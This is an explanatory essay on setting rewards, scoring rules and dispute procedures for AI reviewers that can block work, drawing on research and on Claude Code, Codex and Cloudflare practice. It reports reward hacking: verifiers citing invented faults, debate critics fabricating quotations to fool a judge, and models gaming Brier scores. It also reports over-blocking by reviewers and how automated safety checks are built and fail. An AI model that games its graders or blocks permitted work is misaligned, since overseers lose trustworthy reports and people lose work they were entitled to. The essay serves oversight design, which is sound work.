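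Suppose a reviewer earns a reward *r* for each objection that someone confirms, loses a penalty *c* for each one that someone refutes, and gets nothing for silence. If an objection has probability *p* of being correct, raising it earns *pr* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. This beats silence when:

*p* > *c* ÷ (*r* + *c*)

With no penalty for wrong objections, the confidence threshold is zero, so any objection with any chance of being right is worth raising. If the penalty is nine times the reward, the threshold is 90%, so a reviewer that is 80% sure a job will destroy invoices scores higher on average by not objecting.

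The principal's threshold for blocking is *B* ÷ (*B* + *M*), where *B* is the harm from a false block and *M* the harm from a false approval. The reviewer's threshold matches it when the ratio of penalty to reward, *c* ÷ *r*, equals *B* ÷ *M*. For the deletion job without a backup, the threshold is 1%, so the penalty should be 1/99 of the reward. With a backup, the threshold is 20%, so the penalty should be a quarter of the reward.

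If the company also gives a reward of *s* for a correct approval and deducts *m* for a missed defect, the threshold becomes (*c* + *s*) ÷ (*c* + *s* + *r* + *m*). The company has to set all four amounts together because the threshold depends on each of them. It should also merge duplicate findings before giving rewards, or the reviewer can collect three rewards by describing one defect three ways.

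### Training can cancel the penalty

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) studied the same rule in question-answering models that may decline to answer. It found that the size of the penalty often has no effect under GRPO, a common training method. GRPO generates several responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

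Suppose a reviewer raises a false objection in half of its responses, losing 1 point each time, and raises no objection in the other half, getting 0. After the adjustment, the scores are −1 and +1. They would be the same with a 99-point penalty, because the division removes the difference in penalty size. The penalty's size has some effect only in groups with three different rewards, which He and colleagues found were rare. When they reproduced an earlier method that used GRPO, the model declined about equally often at every penalty.

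The remedy leaves out the division and shrinks the rewards where the penalty would be enormous. With these changes, a model with 4 billion parameters declined about 19% of questions when the prompt set a target of 10% accuracy, and about 49% when the target was 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. A theoretically correct penalty therefore sets the threshold only approximately, and the principal still has to measure the reviewer on known items.

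### Ask the reviewer for a probability

A fixed penalty also ties the reviewer to one threshold, although the right threshold for the deletion job changes as soon as somebody makes a backup. Instead, the reviewer can state a probability and let the principal decide what to do with it. The company then needs to score those forecasts with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best, on average, by stating the probability it believes.

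The Brier score is a common one. The reviewer states a probability *q* that the work has a defect, and its loss is the squared difference between *q* and the truth, which is 1 for a defect and 0 for sound work. The table shows the losses for a reviewer that believes the chance of a defect is 10%.

| Stated probability | Loss if defective | Loss if sound | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
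| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The honest answer has the lowest average loss. Since 10% lies between the two thresholds, a principal who gets that answer would block the job if there is no backup and let it run if there is one.

The Brier score can fail when the reviewer chooses what to forecast. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can then give an answer it knows is wrong, state almost no confidence in it, and receive almost no penalty. The paper reports that models did this on practical datasets. A reviewer could do the same by dropping a serious objection it believes at 50%, which has an average loss of 0.25, and raising an absurd one at 0%, which has a loss of zero if the objection is wrong.

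*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) prevents this by adding a point for a correct answer. An answer that has probability *p* of being right, and honestly reports that probability, then earns *p*² on average, so answers more likely to be right earn more. Tan and colleagues show that this works only if the Brier part counts no more than the point for being right.

That solution works less well for a reviewer than for a model that must give exactly one answer. Since *p*² is never negative and raising no objections scores zero, each extra objection adds a little reward, so the reviewer again has an incentive to over-report. It seems safer to score one probability per submission, for a fixed question such as "Does this version have a defect that should block it?" The reviewer can't swap that question for an easier one, so the plain Brier score is enough.

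### Check that the reported faults exist

An accurate probability, or a correct verdict, can still come with invented reasons. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, met this problem while training a model to review mathematical proofs, which Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe. The training had four steps:

1. Experts scored proofs that a model had written for competition problems. A complete proof got 1, a proof with minor errors 0.5 and a fatally flawed one 0.
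2. A reviewer model, the verifier, learned to list each proof's faults and predict its score. Its reward was one minus the gap between its score and the experts' score.
3. Experts graded the verifier's reviews on whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades.
4. The verifier trained further, with its reward from step 2 multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade.

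Under step 2 alone, a verifier could earn the full reward even if the error it cited did not exist. For example, if the experts gave a proof 0.5 because of an error in line 9, the verifier could also give 0.5 but cite an imaginary gap in line 3. After step 4, it would earn nothing if the meta-verifier detected that the gap was imaginary.

On proofs set aside for testing, the average grade of the verifier's reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. So it became better at giving reasons, but some of the gain may come from learning which flaws the meta-verifier misses, because the meta-verifier assigned those grades and the verifier was trained to earn high ones. Shao and colleagues later used the two kinds of check to label new proofs automatically. They report that the labels agreed well with experts, but they give no figures.

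The meta-verifier also ignores faults the verifier misses. Its instructions are to accept a review that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious ones. Only the score reward discourages missing faults, and sometimes too weakly. For example, if experts scored a proof 0.5 because of a minor error, a review that finds the error, gives the right score and adds one invented fault earns 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. A review that finds nothing and gives the proof full marks also earns 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A company that copies this method should check that its reviewer hasn't started to miss more defects.

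Using a third model to check the meta-verifier would leave that third model unchecked. *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by replacing the checking model with a simple rule. Its verifier draws a box around each mistake it finds in an image, and a program measures how far the box overlaps the correct one. One model scored 65.4% on a benchmark for this task before training, 67.1% after training with the box reward, and 67.0% after training with another model grading its written explanations. Both gains were small, but computing the box reward took about a thousandth of the time that model grading took.

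The equivalent for code is to require the reviewer to supply an input that makes the code fail, and to have a program check that it does. Proofs and safety arguments can't be tested this way, so someone has to grade a sample of the meta-verifier's decisions.

### Reward the effect on the work

An objection can improve work or spoil work that was already sound. A reward based only on the final version treats work that was sound all along the same as work that the review fixed. *ReCrit* separates four outcomes when training the model that receives the criticism. That model first answers a science question, then decides after the criticism whether to change its answer.

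| Answer before criticism | Answer after criticism | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |

On a two-option question, these amounts favour changing the answer when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 1.6 ÷ 2.7, or about 59%.

With a 9-billion-parameter model, rewarding only the final answer achieved almost nothing, because criticism led the model to correct 3.9% of its answers and spoil 3.7%. A reward that separated the four outcomes raised corrections to 7.5% and lowered spoiled answers to 3.3%. The complete system spoiled 4.6%, compared with 2.7% for the untrained model, but it corrected far more, at 13.5%. Part of the complete system's further improvement came from a separate model that settles the final answer.

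Raising the penalty for staying wrong from 0 to 0.1, the smallest amount in the table, increased corrections, but at 0.4 the model corrected fewer answers and changed more right answers to wrong ones. All the questions had answers that a judge could easily mark.

Scoring a reviewer this way would be less fair, because the outcome also depends on the agent's repair. In the deletion job, the reviewer correctly objected that the job emptied the archive of old invoices, but the agent's repair then wrongly spared a table of home addresses. The work was defective before and after, so the reviewer would lose 0.1 for a correct objection. The four outcomes are better for training the agent that makes the repairs, and the company can score the reviewer by testing its objection directly.

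### What a critic learns when it is paid to win

Google DeepMind tried a harsher reward in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026). It trained one model both as a solver, which answered mathematics problems, and as a critic, which commented on the solutions. A weaker model, the judge, voted eight times on whether each answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes it won, *r*, and the critic's was 1 − *r*, so the critic gained nothing by admitting that a solution was correct.

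One version of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only flaws that mattered. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same way as a critic told to attack. It had learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, but also to quibble over ambiguous wording. Against a weakened judge, the critic regularly made up quotations from the solution. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time.

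Yet the debate helped the solver, whose accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held steady. Without a critic, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as it learned to fool the judge. A critic with this reward can therefore help train another model, but a company shouldn't give it the power to block work.

Kenton and colleagues also rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured. The critic improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. It learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when they rewarded it for that alone. For a reviewer that can block, rewarding accurate verdicts seems better than rewarding persuasion.

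*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that a critic improved the judge's decisions in three of five pairings of models and tasks. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and where the judge treated its objections as claims to verify rather than taking them on trust.

### When confirmation comes late or never

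Rewarding a reviewer for correct objections requires someone to find out which objections were correct. For a rare harm, this can take years, and a block may prevent the event that would have shown the objection was correct.

Suppose the penalty for a refuted warning is a quarter of the reward for a confirmed one. The reviewer then gains on average by raising any warning that is more than 20% likely to be correct. If the company can confirm only a quarter of correct warnings in time and counts the rest as refuted, that threshold rises to 80%. If it can confirm fewer than a fifth, the reviewer loses on average even by raising warnings that are certain to be correct. With a quarter confirmed, leaving unconfirmed warnings unscored lowers the threshold to 50% if the company still refutes every false one. Multiplying the reward for this kind of warning by four would then bring the threshold back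 to 20%, provided the company knows how many correct warnings it fails to confirm.

Scoring the scenario is often easier than waiting for the event. For example, an engineer can show in a copy of the database that the job would delete invoices. The company can also train and test the reviewer on items known to have rare but serious defects. For a safety argument, the company has to rely on the separate judgements of several experts.

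Raising the penalty for false alarms because they are annoying can suppress correct warnings just as much as false ones. One way to keep the correct warnings is to let the reviewer report a concern it is unsure about as advice that doesn't stop the work. Wrong advice also needs a small penalty, or the reviewer will over-report through advice instead.

### Don't let the author pay the reviewer

A company could avoid the wait by rewarding the reviewer whenever the author changes the work in response to an objection. But authors tend to accept objections that are easy to satisfy. A reviewer rewarded this way could learn to ask for better variable names and drop objections that would take the author a week to address. If authors can also choose the reviewer, they may pick one that approves quickly.

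Human auditors have shown how strong this pressure can be. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. At random, the researchers moved about half of the plants to a different system:

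- The researchers assigned the auditors at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900. Plants in the usual system paid an average of 24,000, often less than the measurements cost.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the engineers found 59% over it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so better auditors can't fully explain the change.

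The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or 0.11 to 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Gujarat began assigning auditors at random statewide in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but the researchers didn't randomise the timing. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% for the engineers.

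An AI reviewer has no fee to protect, but the people who train, choose and configure it can create the same pressure. The principal should therefore choose the reviewer, and somebody independent should recheck a random sample of its verdicts, including approvals. Rechecking only blocks will catch false blocks but never false approvals, which will teach the reviewer to be lenient.

### Instructions that need no training

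A company that can't retrain its reviewer can still rewrite the instructions. For the deletion job, they might read:

> Check this change only against the attached requirements. Report a fault as blocking only if it violates one of them. For each blocking fault, name the requirement and the line, give an input that shows the failure, and state the probability that you are right. List other suggestions as non-blocking advice. If you find no blocking fault, approve the change and list what you checked.

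The last sentence allows the reviewer to list no faults, but not to submit an empty review. DeepSeek's instructions similarly require the verifier to go through the steps it doubted and explain why any that turned out to be correct are correct. This gives the reviewer something to report other than a fault, and it lets the principal see whether the reviewer looked at the archive at all.

If blocking faults had been kept separate from advice, the reviewer could have suggested the dry-run mode in round four without stopping the job. The principal should write the criteria before the first review and give the author the same text. DeepSeek's three scores are a useful model because they distinguish minor errors from fatal ones in advance. A company could block work for fatal errors and only comment on minor ones.

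The instructions can also state the threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model how confident it must be to answer, along with the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". For the deletion job with a backup, the instruction would be: "Block only if the chance of a blocking defect is above 20%. A correct block earns 1 point, a false block loses 0.25, and not blocking earns 0." The points only explain the threshold, since nobody is training the reviewer. He and colleagues found it hard to train a model to follow such targets, so a reviewer without that training may follow them poorly.

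Rewards can override instructions, as they did in DeepMind's study, though the critic there was still in training. A finished model may respond better to instructions, as the models in Shahriar and colleagues' test did, but the principal should still test the new wording on known items.

The reviewer's stated probabilities need the same check. When the reviewer gives objections a 90% chance of being correct, about nine in ten of them should be. If only half are, the principal can treat "90%" as 50% when deciding whether to block, as long as the reviewer and its instructions stay the same.

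## Settle a standing block

Evidence about a block can conflict even after careful checks. For example, nobody may be able to reproduce the reviewer's latest objection, although its first three were correct. One way to combine such evidence is to give each explanation of the block a probability and update the probabilities after every result.

### One case, worked through

This case, including its numbers, is invented and continues the story of the deletion job. Suppose the company settles the conflict over the logs by having the job record a random reference for each deleted account instead of the account number. The privacy reviewer approves. The first reviewer then blocks the seventh version because it "mishandles the invoices of customers who have merged two accounts".

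The job may really delete those invoices. The reviewer may instead be applying a new standard, for example that the job should move the invoices to the surviving account, or may be over-reporting. The principal starts by giving these three explanations probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that exactly one is true.

An engineer merges two accounts in a copy of the database, closes the merged account and runs the job. The invoices survive. The principal puts the chance of this result at 0.2 if there is a real defect, since the engineer may have tried the wrong kind of merger, 0.6 if the standard has changed, and 0.7 if the reviewer is over-reporting. The last two are well below 1 because such objections are often too vague to test.

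To update, the principal multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the result, getting 0.10, 0.12 and 0.21, then divides each product by their sum, 0.43. The principal then submits 20 changes known to be sound, and the reviewer blocks 8. The same calculation, using the chances of that result, gives the bottom row.

| | Real defect | Changed standard | Over-reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
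| Starting probability | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Chance of a failed reproduction | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Probability after the failed reproduction | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Chance of frequent blocks on sound items | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Probability after both results | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

A successful reproduction would have reversed this. Suppose the test would show the invoices disappearing with probability 0.7 if the defect is real and 0.02 if it isn't, since only a faulty test could produce that result without a defect. The probability of a defect would then rise to 0.97, or to 0.91 after accounting for the reviewer's poor performance on the known items, and the author would have to repair the job.

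The 0.08 is probably too low, because the calculation assumes that a reviewer that over-reports can't also be right. If the principal raises the chance of frequent false blocks given a real defect from 0.1 to 0.3, the probability of a defect rises to 0.20. It's worth trying a few such changes before relying on the answer.

Even if the probability of a real defect is only about 0.08, blocking may be the right choice. Without a backup of the invoices, a false block costs $1,000 and a false approval $99,000, so the expected cost is about $920 for blocking and $7,800 for approving. The principal should hold the job, although the reviewer is probably wrong. With a backup, a false approval costs $4,000, so the expected cost of approving falls to about $315 and the job can run. If the probability of a real defect is 0.20, however, blocking and approving cost about the same even with the backup.

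Failing to find the fault is weaker evidence that there isn't one when the disputed work is a safety argument rather than code. Suppose three experts read the disputed step separately and none finds a gap. The principal puts the chance of that result at 0.5 if there is a gap and 0.8 if there isn't. With the same result on the known items, the probability of a real gap would be 0.16, twice as high as for the code.

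### Choose what to do with the block

| Decision | When it fits | In the deletion job |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the defect | Someone has reproduced it, and the author's repairs usually work | The invoices disappear in the test |
| Narrow the change | The rest of the work doesn't need the disputed part | The job skips merged accounts |
| Approve a reversible part | The company can undo a mistake | The job hides the data, and a later step deletes it |
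| Freeze the criteria and review once more | The standard has probably changed | The principal writes down how to treat merged accounts |
| Seek an independent reviewer | No test can settle the objection | A privacy lawyer judges whether the logs are acceptable |
| Overrule the block and record the reasons | The chance of a defect is below the threshold for blocking | The company has a backup |
| Replace the reviewer | It still can't tell sound work from defective work after its instructions change | It blocks most known items of both kinds |

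Several of these options can be combined. In the worked case, the company could back up the invoices, overrule the block and then correct the reviewer's instructions. Narrowing the change would also work, but someone would have to delete the personal data in merged accounts by hand, because the ninety-day rule still applies to those accounts.

If the reviewer had blocked few of the sound items, freezing the criteria would be the better choice. Suppose the chance of that result was 90% given a real defect, 90% given a changed standard and 50% given over-reporting. The probabilities would then be about 30% for a defect, 36% for a changed standard and 35% for over-reporting. The principal would give the author and the reviewer the same written criteria and allow one more review in a new session. The block should stand in the meantime, because 30% is above the 20% threshold that applies with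 a backup. If somebody reproduces a serious fault, it should still count, even if the frozen criteria left it out.

A model from another company is a cheap independent reviewer, but it also raises false objections. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) checked five weeks of logs from a set-up in which Codex, Grok or Gemini reviews changes after Claude. Of 51 second reviews, 45 found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and 29 found a serious one. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong. The counts are rough, as paddo acknowledges, because some code changed between the two reviews and one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 serious finds. They also concern defects that Claude missed, not disputed objections. To settle a block, the principal should ask the second model specifically about the disputed objection, because a new general review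 would mostly add more objections.

Replacing the reviewer in the middle of a dispute can become a search for one who will approve the work. The principal can avoid this by choosing the replacement before showing it the disputed work, based on how well it reviews items whose correct verdicts are already known. The principal can also keep the old objections on record until someone has checked them.

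### Who should decide

The author shouldn't decide whether a standing block holds, because its job is to get the work finished. Trębacz and colleagues give this as a reason for separating Codex's reviewing agent from its working agent, which is under pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle. The reviewer shouldn't decide either, because a model asked again about its own rejection usually repeats it, whether or not the rejection was right.

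The author can also influence the decision by arguing well. The check in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the check to approve something dangerous. Anthropic also removes the output of the agent's tools because an attacker could plant instructions there. When Anthropic included both, the check did worse on a test set of overeager actions. When the check received only the commands, it let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

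A person settling a dispute can do something similar by reading the requirement, the disputed version and the test output before the author's and reviewer's arguments. That person should have authority over the requirement, answer for the harm if the decision is wrong, and have had no part in writing the work. For the deletion job, this might be the manager responsible for customer records, with an engineer to run the tests.

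That person shouldn't have to make many of these decisions in a row. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The automated check's refusal rate stayed the same. Sending a person a few disputes with the test results attached should work better than sending every denial as it happens, though the experiment didn't test this.

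A company may also have less independent review than it thinks. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a tool that reads a policy file to find how many people must approve a change. The person who wrote the change can count as one of them, so if the policy requires one person, nobody else has to review it. If the policy requires none, a change written by a bot can merge without any person seeing it. If GitHub, which hosts the code, requires one approval, Claude's own approval can satisfy that rule. The principal should check these settings before a dispute, because they determine who can end it.

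### Cloudflare's coordinating reviewer

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare runs up to seven specialised AI reviewers on each pull request. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how a coordinating agent merges their duplicate findings, drops speculative ones and reads the source code when it is unsure. The coordinator blocks the merge over a critical finding or a risk to production, but still approves otherwise clean work with a single warning.

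When an author submits a new version, the coordinator receives its last review and the state of each finding. It must repeat unfixed findings, but it doesn't reopen any that a developer has closed unless the problem has become materially worse. If a developer replies "won't fix", it treats the finding as resolved. If the reply is "I disagree", it reads the reasons and then closes the finding or argues back. These rules should prevent many repeated complaints, but the reviewer still judges its own objections, and a developer can dismiss a correct one by replying "won't fix". A company whose authors are AI agents shouldn't let them dismiss findings this way.

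A human reviewer can also overrule the whole AI review by commenting "break glass", which makes the system approve the merge request. This happened in 288 (0.6%) of 48,095 merge requests between March 10 and April 9, 2026.

The rate sounds very low, but it includes all the merge requests that the reviewer didn't block. Cloudflare doesn't publish the number of blocks. If there were 7,000, then 288 overrides would be about 4% of them, and if there were 2,000, about 14%. An override also doesn't show that the reviewer was wrong, because an engineer may use one to release an urgent repair or to get past an outage at the company that supplies the model. Cloudflare records every override but doesn't report how many of the overruled objections were correct.

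### The Claude Code team's process

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a process that blocks more readily. Several agents look for bugs, others vote on each finding, and a separate review covers security. Any open finding from either review blocks the merge. A model also judges how risky the change is, which determines whether two people, one or none must approve it. Some parts of the code, including billing, always need a person's approval, and according to paddo an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

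InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one of the team's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. Serious defects can turn up well after the third round, so a limit like this is safe only if open findings still block the merge when the reviewer stops.

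InfoQ reports that the team also had a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. Such objections can be correct and still be a poor reason to block. The principal can record the old fault as separate work and let the change go ahead, unless the change makes the fault worse or more likely to do harm. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes a separate grey label for bugs that were there before the change.

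The team uses reverts (merged changes that it later had to undo) and incidents as its guardrail. Wang reports that from June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share reverted fell by more than 40%. That is good evidence that faster merging didn't let through a larger share of bad changes. But the total number of reverts could still have risen. Twice as many merges with a 40% lower revert share would mean 20% more reverts. Reverts also can't reveal false blocks, because nobody can revert a change that never merged.

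Anthropic's engineers mark less than 1% of the review findings as incorrect, according to the company's announcement of the product. The true share of wrong findings is probably higher, because engineers may not mark every mistaken one. Users dismiss a finding by resolving its comment thread, according to the documentation, but a thread can also close after a repair. A company that wants to know its own override rate therefore has to record whether each finding was dismissed or fixed.

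Anthropic recommends that customers give the reviewer a weaker role. In *AI in the PR review loop*, the reviewer's findings neither approve nor block a change on their own, and the person responsible for that part of the code must approve the change. The AI reviewer therefore can't impose a standing block unless the company chooses to make merging depend on its findings.

### When coding agents hit repeated denials

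Claude Code and Codex both stop after three denials in a row or a larger total. In an interactive session, Claude Code then prompts a person. Without a user interface, it ends the process because nobody is there to respond. Codex ends the agent's current turn with a warning. According to OpenAI's documentation, any result other than a denial resets Codex's count of consecutive denials, and Codex notifies the agent that a timed-out review isn't proof of danger.

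At the 0.4% false-block rate that Anthropic measured, Claude Code would wrongly deny about 20 of every 5,000 harmless actions, so a very long session could reach the 20-denial limit through errors alone. Three denials in a row can also come from one misunderstanding if the agent tries three versions of the same command.

Codex has an unusually narrow override. A user can approve one recently denied action for a single retry. The approval doesn't cover similar actions, and the reviewer checks the retry again. It takes the user's approval into account but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial. This is a good model for overruling other blocks because it keeps one hurried decision from becoming a general permission.

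In Claude Code's auto mode, where a check replaces manual approval, users can't overrule some denials. One of these covers sending code or secrets to an outside service. According to Anthropic, a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Gusto, a software company, who does this by leaving auto mode and checking each action by hand.

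OpenAI monitors how often users override denials, but neither it nor Anthropic gives a rate, so the published error rates are more informative. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex's reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions that users had already approved. The other 0.9% are probably mostly false blocks, though some of the users may have approved something dangerous. The reviewer denied 90.3% of invented cases of overeager behaviour.

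About 10% of Gusto's sessions included a denial. Vorwerck treats this as evidence that the check is useful. It may be, but false blocks alone could produce the same figure. With a 0.4% false-block rate and independent errors, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one mistaken denial. Gusto would have to look at a sample of the denied actions to find out how many were dangerous.

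### Check overrulings against later incidents

Whoever overrules a block should record the objection, the version of the work, the test results, the estimated chance of a defect and the harm that a wrong decision could cause. They should also set a date for checking what happened. For the deletion job, an engineer could compare the invoices with the backup after the first night and again after a month.

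If the principal puts the chance of a defect at 8% in each of 100 such cases, about 8 should turn out to have one. If 20 do, the principal is overruling too readily. With only a few cases, the lack of an incident proves little, since ten overrulings without a defect are still consistent with a true rate of up to about 26%.

The blocks that the principal upheld need checking too, even though the blocked work never ran. The company can test a random sample of that work in a copy of the system, or have an independent person examine it. For safety arguments, independent examination may be the only option.

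According to paddo, the Claude Code team turns every past incident into a test case for its reviewer and keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if the score improves. A company that copies this should also add test cases of sound work that the reviewer wrongly blocked, so that the score doesn't favour over-reporting.
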